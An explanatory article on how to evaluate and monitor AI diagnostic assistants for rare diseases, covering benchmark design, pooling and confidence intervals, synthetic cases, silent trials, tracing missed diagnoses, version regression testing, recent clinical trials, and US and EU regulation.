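RarelensBench differs from a family practice in other ways. The team removed 63% of the collected cases, some because they were duplicates and others because they lacked enough detail or evidence for the diagnosis, whereas a family doctor also has to see patients whose stories are vague. DeepSeek-V3 reconstructed each "first visit" from a finished report or hospital record. It left out later test results, but whoever wrote the history may have known the diagnosis and chosen details with it in mind.

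It is also not entirely clear which data and model produced the published results. *RareAlert*, the January 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the dataset with 38,737 rare cases and a 4-billion-parameter model. The later RareLens paper describes 42,836 rare cases and a 32-billion-parameter model. Both papers nevertheless report the same sensitivity, specificity, PPV and overall accuracy to three decimal places. They give a PPV of 82%, which fits the later case counts, but the January paper's counts imply about 79%. The January paper may have combined new results with an old description of the data. Developers should publish the exact model and dataset versions with every score.

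### When to pool diseases

Evaluators will rarely have enough patients to assess each disease separately. They can reasonably pool diseases if the tool is likely to succeed or fail on them for similar reasons and the doctor would take the same next step. Reese and colleagues pooled the genetic forms of Bardet–Biedl syndrome, which makes sense when the tool receives no genetic data. It would make less sense to pool a treatable metabolic emergency with a slowly progressing bone disorder, because missing the emergency does far more harm.

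Pooling can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a test includes ten patients with each of ten diseases. For eight of the diseases the tool identifies all ten patients, and for the other two it identifies none. Treating the 100 patients as independent, with 80 successes, gives a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. But the test sampled only ten diseases, and eight successes in ten give an interval of 44% to 97%.

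Reese and colleagues' score of 35.5% for Exomiser has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if all 5,213 patients count as independent, and about 5 points if only the 378 diseases do. Most results will fall between these extremes. Evaluators can allow for dependence between patients with the same disease with a bootstrap that draws whole diseases instead of individual patients.

### What synthetic cases can test

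Synthetic patients are useful for controlled experiments. Evaluators can remove the girl's night blindness, change her age, or add an unrelated rash, then see how the tool's list changes. They can also check whether the tool covers a particular disease, and whether it still does after an update.

Synthetic cases can't show how often a tool will be right about real patients, whose symptoms may not match the published description. If a disease profile is based on seven patients, generating 10,000 synthetic cases from it adds no information about what an eighth patient would look like. And if the cases come from the same Orphanet or HPO profiles that the tool uses, the test mostly measures whether the tool can recognise its own data.

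Writing style can also affect the score. For example, RareScale's small model, trained only on chats written by GPT-4o, did half as well on those written by Claude. Evaluators should therefore report results on synthetic and real cases separately and never use synthetic cases to fill a quota of rare patients.

### Which results to report separately

A good average can hide the failures that matter most. A tool that finds the disease in 320 of 400 rare cases (80%) could have found it in 298 of 350 patients with untreatable diseases (85%) but only 22 of 50 with treatable ones (44%).

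Evaluators should report top-k recall for the rare cases separately by prevalence, specialty, age and treatability, with the number of patients and diseases in each group. They should also report false alarms per 1,000 consecutive patients, and give separate results for the mimics and the held-out diseases. They should include a confidence interval with every estimate.

Small groups will still produce misleading results. RareLens had the best top-1 score in 33 of 43 specialties at the first visit, but its developers note that its advantage was most consistent in specialties with enough cases. With 43 95% intervals, about two would miss the true value by chance. Before they run the test, evaluators should therefore name the few groups that matter most, such as children with treatable diseases, and make sure those groups are large enough.

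### Should each disease have a minimum number of cases?

A fixed minimum, such as 30 cases, would stop a developer from claiming that a tool can detect a disease on the basis of one correct diagnosis. The rule would be easy to check and hard to change after the results came in. *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis* set a similar limit. It did not analyse a symptom separately by age if any of the four combinations of symptom (present or absent) and cancer (present or absent) contained fewer than ten people.

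But requiring a minimum number of cases for every disease in a test would exclude most rare diseases. Many have only a few dozen recorded patients worldwide. RaDaR's main test set, which has at most three cases per disease, would lose all 3,727 of its diseases. Developers would also have less reason to improve their tools on the rarest diseases if those diseases never counted towards a score.

The number of cases needed also depends on how low a miss rate the evaluation has to show. Thirty cases without a miss can support a claim that the tool misses no more than about 10% of patients. For a treatable disease that kills within days, a hospital might want a limit of 1%, which takes about 300 cases without a miss.

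It makes more sense to require a minimum number of patients for claims about a particular disease than for including that disease in the test. Patients with the rarest diseases can still count towards the pooled results. If only three patients with a disease are available, the evaluators can report, for example, that the tool found two of the three, and leave out the percentage.

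## How can rare-disease errors be found once a tool is in use?

A hospital has to search for these errors. Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing once admitted a woman with recurrent abdominal pain and very low blood levels of C4, an immune protein. Doctors discharged her without finding the cause, and nothing in her record marked the discharge as a mistake. She had hereditary angioedema, a rare disorder that causes attacks of swelling. Six years later, Wang, Jiang and colleagues found her by searching old records for patients with such symptoms (*Proactive identification of rare diseases*, 2025).

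### Why routine monitoring misses them

A hospital can easily count crashes, complaints and suggestions that doctors dismiss, but a missed rare disease produces none of these. The patient goes home with a plausible common diagnosis. The correct diagnosis may come years later at another hospital, which has no reason to tell the first about the error.

Tracking overall accuracy hardly helps either. Suppose a hospital sees 20,000 patients with new problems in a year, and 150 of them have an undiagnosed rare disease. If an update cuts the tool's sensitivity for rare diseases from 80% to 40%, the tool misses 60 more patients, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The hospital would need to know every patient's true diagnosis to notice that drop.

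Many rare diseases that doctors diagnose don't show up in diagnosis codes. *Systematic identification of rare disease patients in electronic health records* lists 12,081 rare-disease codes in SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary, but only 357 in ICD-10. A hospital that wants to count these patients should therefore record SNOMED CT or Orphanet codes.

Few hospitals seem to have solved these problems. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI tools after launch, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them.

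### Silent running before launch

In a silent trial, the tool processes current patients' records but doctors don't see its output. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries.

A silent trial can expose faults that tests on old records miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model that, in development, gave a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it 90% of the time. In its first silent trial, that figure was 50%, no better than guessing. After the developers fixed the problems, the figure rose to 85% and 91% on two further sets of silent-trial data.

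Silent running also allows a fair comparison of when the tool first flagged a disease and when doctors first suspected it. Once doctors can see the output, it may prompt their suspicions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) therefore recommends showing that the tool had no influence on care before claiming that it detected a disease earlier than doctors did. It also warns that a model may depend on test results that don't exist until a doctor suspects the disease. For example, a tool adds little if it flags Gaucher disease only after a doctor has ordered the enzyme test for it.

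A two-month silent run at the hypothetical hospital would include about 25 patients with an undiagnosed rare disease, most of whom would still have no diagnosis when it ended. The hospital could use the run to measure false alarms and technical faults, but it would discover the misses only later. It should therefore store every output with its date and software version.

Some problems appear only when clinicians use the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the launch of an LLM assistant, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Slow computer systems often delayed its feedback, which testing before launch had not revealed. Penda also ran the assistant silently for a comparison group of clinicians, which showed what warnings they would have received. A hospital could use the same comparison to test whether seeing the output leads doctors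 to suspect rare diseases sooner.

### Tracing confirmed cases back to the tool

Registries and genetics laboratories can tell a hospital which of its former patients have since received a rare diagnosis. Staff can then look up what the tool listed at each earlier visit. If it never listed the disease, the developers have an error to fix. If the tool listed it but the doctor dismissed the suggestion, a better model might not have helped.

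Chen and colleagues did something similar when they ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients. But their study included only people who received their final diagnosis at one of its two hospitals. A hospital that monitors a tool also needs to trace patients who left and were diagnosed elsewhere, since it is least likely to hear about them.

Staff should check both whether the tool flagged the disease and when. Boardman-Pretty and colleagues found that most of the Turner syndrome patients MendelScan flagged had already been diagnosed, so the flag was no longer useful. Among patients it flagged before diagnosis, the median time from flag to diagnosis ranged from 1 to 170 months, depending on the disease.

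The earlier MendelScan pilot allows a rough check of how many known patients the tool flagged. Buendia and colleagues found 152 people in the local records who already had a diagnosis of one of the 76 diseases. The rules flagged 18 of them, or 12%, and some of those flags may have relied on information that doctors recorded after the diagnosis.

Tracing takes preparation, and the legal agreements for the pilot's data took almost a year. Registries may also supply few cases of any one disease. *Feasibility of machine learning analysis for the identification of patients* combined a patient registry with a national claims database to study primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disease that damages the airways, and had 82 confirmed cases in children.

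Tracing can find only patients who eventually received a diagnosis, so it can make the tool look better than it is, as can any sample of recorded diagnoses.

### Reviewing patients the tool did not flag

A hospital can correct for this by having specialists review a random sample of unflagged patients and test those who might have a rare disease. The absence of a flag may be very weak evidence against a disease. With the median MendelScan rule, it lowers the odds of the disease by 4%.

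Most of the reviews will find nothing. To find more cases for the same effort, the hospital could oversample patients who have come back several times with the same unexplained problem, then reweight the results to correct for this.

The search in Beijing suggests how much work this takes, although it targeted one disease and was not random. Two reviewers examined the records of 2,421 patients who matched the search terms, doctors followed up 111, and tests confirmed hereditary angioedema in three. On average, each new diagnosis required reviewing 807 patients' records and following up 37 patients.

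Reviewers will also miss diseases whose signs nobody wrote down, so their count of missed patients is likely to be too low.

### Repeating the same cases after every update

A tool can change without the hospital buying a new one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new models, organisations adjust prompts, and the documents a system uses change. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash midway through their study, after 50 of 100 patients, because the system had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance.

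A hospital can test each change to the tool by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of rare cases, along with some common ones to check whether it suggests rare diseases too often. It should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version finds the disease in 120 of 200 rare cases and the new one in 122. The new version may have gained 20 cases and lost 18. If ten of the lost cases are treatable emergencies, the hospital should keep the old version for now, despite the new one's higher total.

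An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so staff should run each case several times on both versions. They should also keep the cases private, or developers may train on them.

The hospital should keep newly discovered misses in a separate set rather than add them to the fixed set. The old version failed on all of those cases, so a new version that is no better overall will probably get some of them right and appear to have improved.

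### One year's figures for a hypothetical hospital

Four measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know:

- **Tests and referrals per confirmed diagnosis** show how much work the tool's suggestions cause for each success.
- **Time from first visit to suspicion** ends when a doctor first records the right disease as a possibility or orders a specific test for it.
- **Rare diseases first raised by the tool** are confirmed diagnoses that the tool listed before any doctor recorded a suspicion. To count them, the hospital needs doctors to note their own ideas before they see the output.
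- **Common diseases delayed by a false lead** are those that doctors diagnosed later because they first pursued a rare disease that the tool had suggested.

Suppose the hospital follows the 20,000 patients it sees in one year for three years, long enough for doctors to make many of the slower diagnoses. All the figures are invented.

| Finding | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Patients flagged | 1,000 |
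| Flagged patients with a confirmed rare disease | 80 |
| Of these, first raised by the tool | 30 |
| Tests after a flag | 1,200 |
| Referrals after a flag | 400 |
| Unflagged patients with a rare disease, found by tracing | 20 |
| Rare diseases in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged patients | 4 |
| Delayed common diseases in a random sample of 200 false alarms | 6 |

The hospital ordered 15 tests and made five referrals for each confirmed diagnosis. But doctors had already suspected 50 of the 80 diseases. If 300 of the tests were for patients whose doctors already suspected a rare disease, the other 900 led to the 30 diagnoses that the tool suggested first. That would be 30 tests per diagnosis, twice the overall average.

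Tracing suggests that the tool caught 80 of 100 patients, a sensitivity of 80%. The random sample contained four cases among 1,000 unflagged patients, which corresponds to about 76 among all 19,000. The tool would then have caught 80 of 156 patients, or 51%. Because the sample contains only four cases, the plausible range for sensitivity is wide, from 29% to 79%.

The six delayed diagnoses in 200 false alarms imply about 28 in all 920, with a plausible range of 10 to 59. The tool may therefore have delayed about as many diagnoses of common diseases as there were rare diseases it was the first to suggest. That could still be worthwhile if most of the delays lasted a week and many of the rare diseases were treatable, so the hospital should record how long each delay lasted and what harm it caused.

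Average time to diagnosis can rise when a tool succeeds, because the tool may find patients who have waited decades. Two of the three patients found in Beijing had waited 54 and 56 years. If ten patients have each waited one year and a search finds an eleventh who has waited 56, the average rises from one year to six. The hospital would do better to report how many of each year's new patients had a recorded suspicion of the right disease within six months. When it compares years before and after the launch, it should follow patients from each year for the same length of time.

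### Trials and deployments in 2025 and 2026

Few studies have tested AI assistants in live patient care. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past clinical data, but only six pilot deployments.

The study by Brodeur's team and a randomised trial at Penda both took place in live care. Neither gives a separate rare-disease figure in its main results.

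Brodeur and colleagues tested Google's AMIE, an LLM that interviews patients by text, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. Patients used it before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. For 98 patients, the researchers compared that list with the final diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks later. AMIE ranked that diagnosis first for 56% of them and in its top seven for 90%.

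If 1% of such patients had an undiagnosed rare disease, the study's 98 patients would have included about one. Eight weeks is also short, since half the patients in the European survey waited nine months or more for a diagnosis. No diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. If AMIE and the doctor both mistook a rare disease for a common one, AMIE would have received credit for a wrong answer. The doctors could also read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which makes such shared mistakes more likely.

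The Penda trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was much larger. It randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. A missed rare disease would seldom cause a recognisable treatment failure in that time. The researchers looked separately at hypertension, diabetes and malnutrition, and grouped other diagnoses into broad categories such as "respiratory".

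Both studies are useful evidence about ordinary patients, but neither shows that an assistant is safe for people with rare diseases. Specialised tools have had little routine use in Britain. In February 2026, Boardman-Pretty and colleagues wrote that they knew of no decision support tool for rare diseases that the National Health Service had adopted.

### What the rules and reporting standards ask for

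None of the main rules or reporting standards requires separate results for rare diseases.

| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | Legally binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Final, January 2026 | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force, with changes proposed | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force, but duties for AI in medical devices start in August 2028 | Yes |
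| DECIDE-AI | Published in 2022 | No |
| STARD-AI | Published in 2025 | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Published in 2025 | No |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Software can fall outside device regulation if it gives a health professional recommendations based on ordinary medical information and lets them review the reasons independently. An LLM that lists possible diseases from symptoms and laboratory values could meet these conditions.

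A tool that analyses a face photograph or a patient's genetic variants for medical purposes would still count as a device, as would one that advises patients directly. The FDA also regulates software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because doctors in a hurry are more prone to automation bias.

For software outside device regulation, the guidance recommends that developers describe their test data and results, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Patients with rare diseases would fit that description well, but the recommendation doesn't mention them. The FDA has also withdrawn separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

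The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate a device's clinical performance and keep collecting data after its launch. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including rules on how well test data must represent the intended patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the new deadline for high-risk AI in products, including medical devices.

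The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties that other product laws already cover, and it allows more real-world testing of AI medical devices, with safeguards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and change the list of product laws in the AI Act.

The three reporting standards tell researchers what to include in a paper:

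- DECIDE-AI covers early use in clinics. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* counts 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and notes that researchers should state the target condition and the intended users.
- STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists the origin of the data, the labelling of cases, external testing and fairness among its concerns.
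- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of LLMs in healthcare. Brodeur and colleagues followed it, and their main results still don't separate rare diseases from common ones.

These standards can make a gap in the evidence easier to see, but they don't require anyone to fill it. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* adds that STARD-AI's effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it, and that its length may discourage them.

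### Objections to stricter demands

Cost is the most obvious objection. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive, but recommends silent trials as an earlier and safer step. Running the model may cost little. At Penda, the LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient, which would be $800 for the hypothetical hospital's 20,000 patients. Staff time would cost far more. If a specialist took 10 to 30 minutes over each record, as reviewers did in the MendelScan pilot, reviewing a sample of 1,000 unflagged patients would take 167 to 500 hours. Hospitals that use the same tool could share that work.

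A silent run can also harm patients by delaying diagnoses. If the tool would be the first to suggest a rare disease in 30 cases a year, a two-month run would delay about five of those suggestions. That delay seems acceptable for catching a fault as serious as the one that reduced a model to guessing. The hospital could also let a safety reviewer see warnings about treatable emergencies during the run, and exclude those patients when comparing how early the tool and the doctors suggested each disease.

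Some people think regulators already ask too much. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back new tools. EU lawmakers justified this year's amendment by saying that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected", partly because technical standards were late.

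Those are reasonable arguments against requiring a large trial for every rare disease, a rule that would also keep tools for the rarest diseases off the market. They are weaker arguments against asking developers to store outputs, publish the results of tracing and name the groups of diseases they haven't tested. A small company could do all three if hospitals and registries gave it access to the data.

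Stricter rules for specialised tools might also lead doctors to use general chatbots instead. If a doctor describes a patient to a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital has no record of the chatbot's answer to check when the patient is correctly diagnosed three years later. Hospitals could reduce that risk by providing an assistant that stores its answers and is at least as convenient to use.
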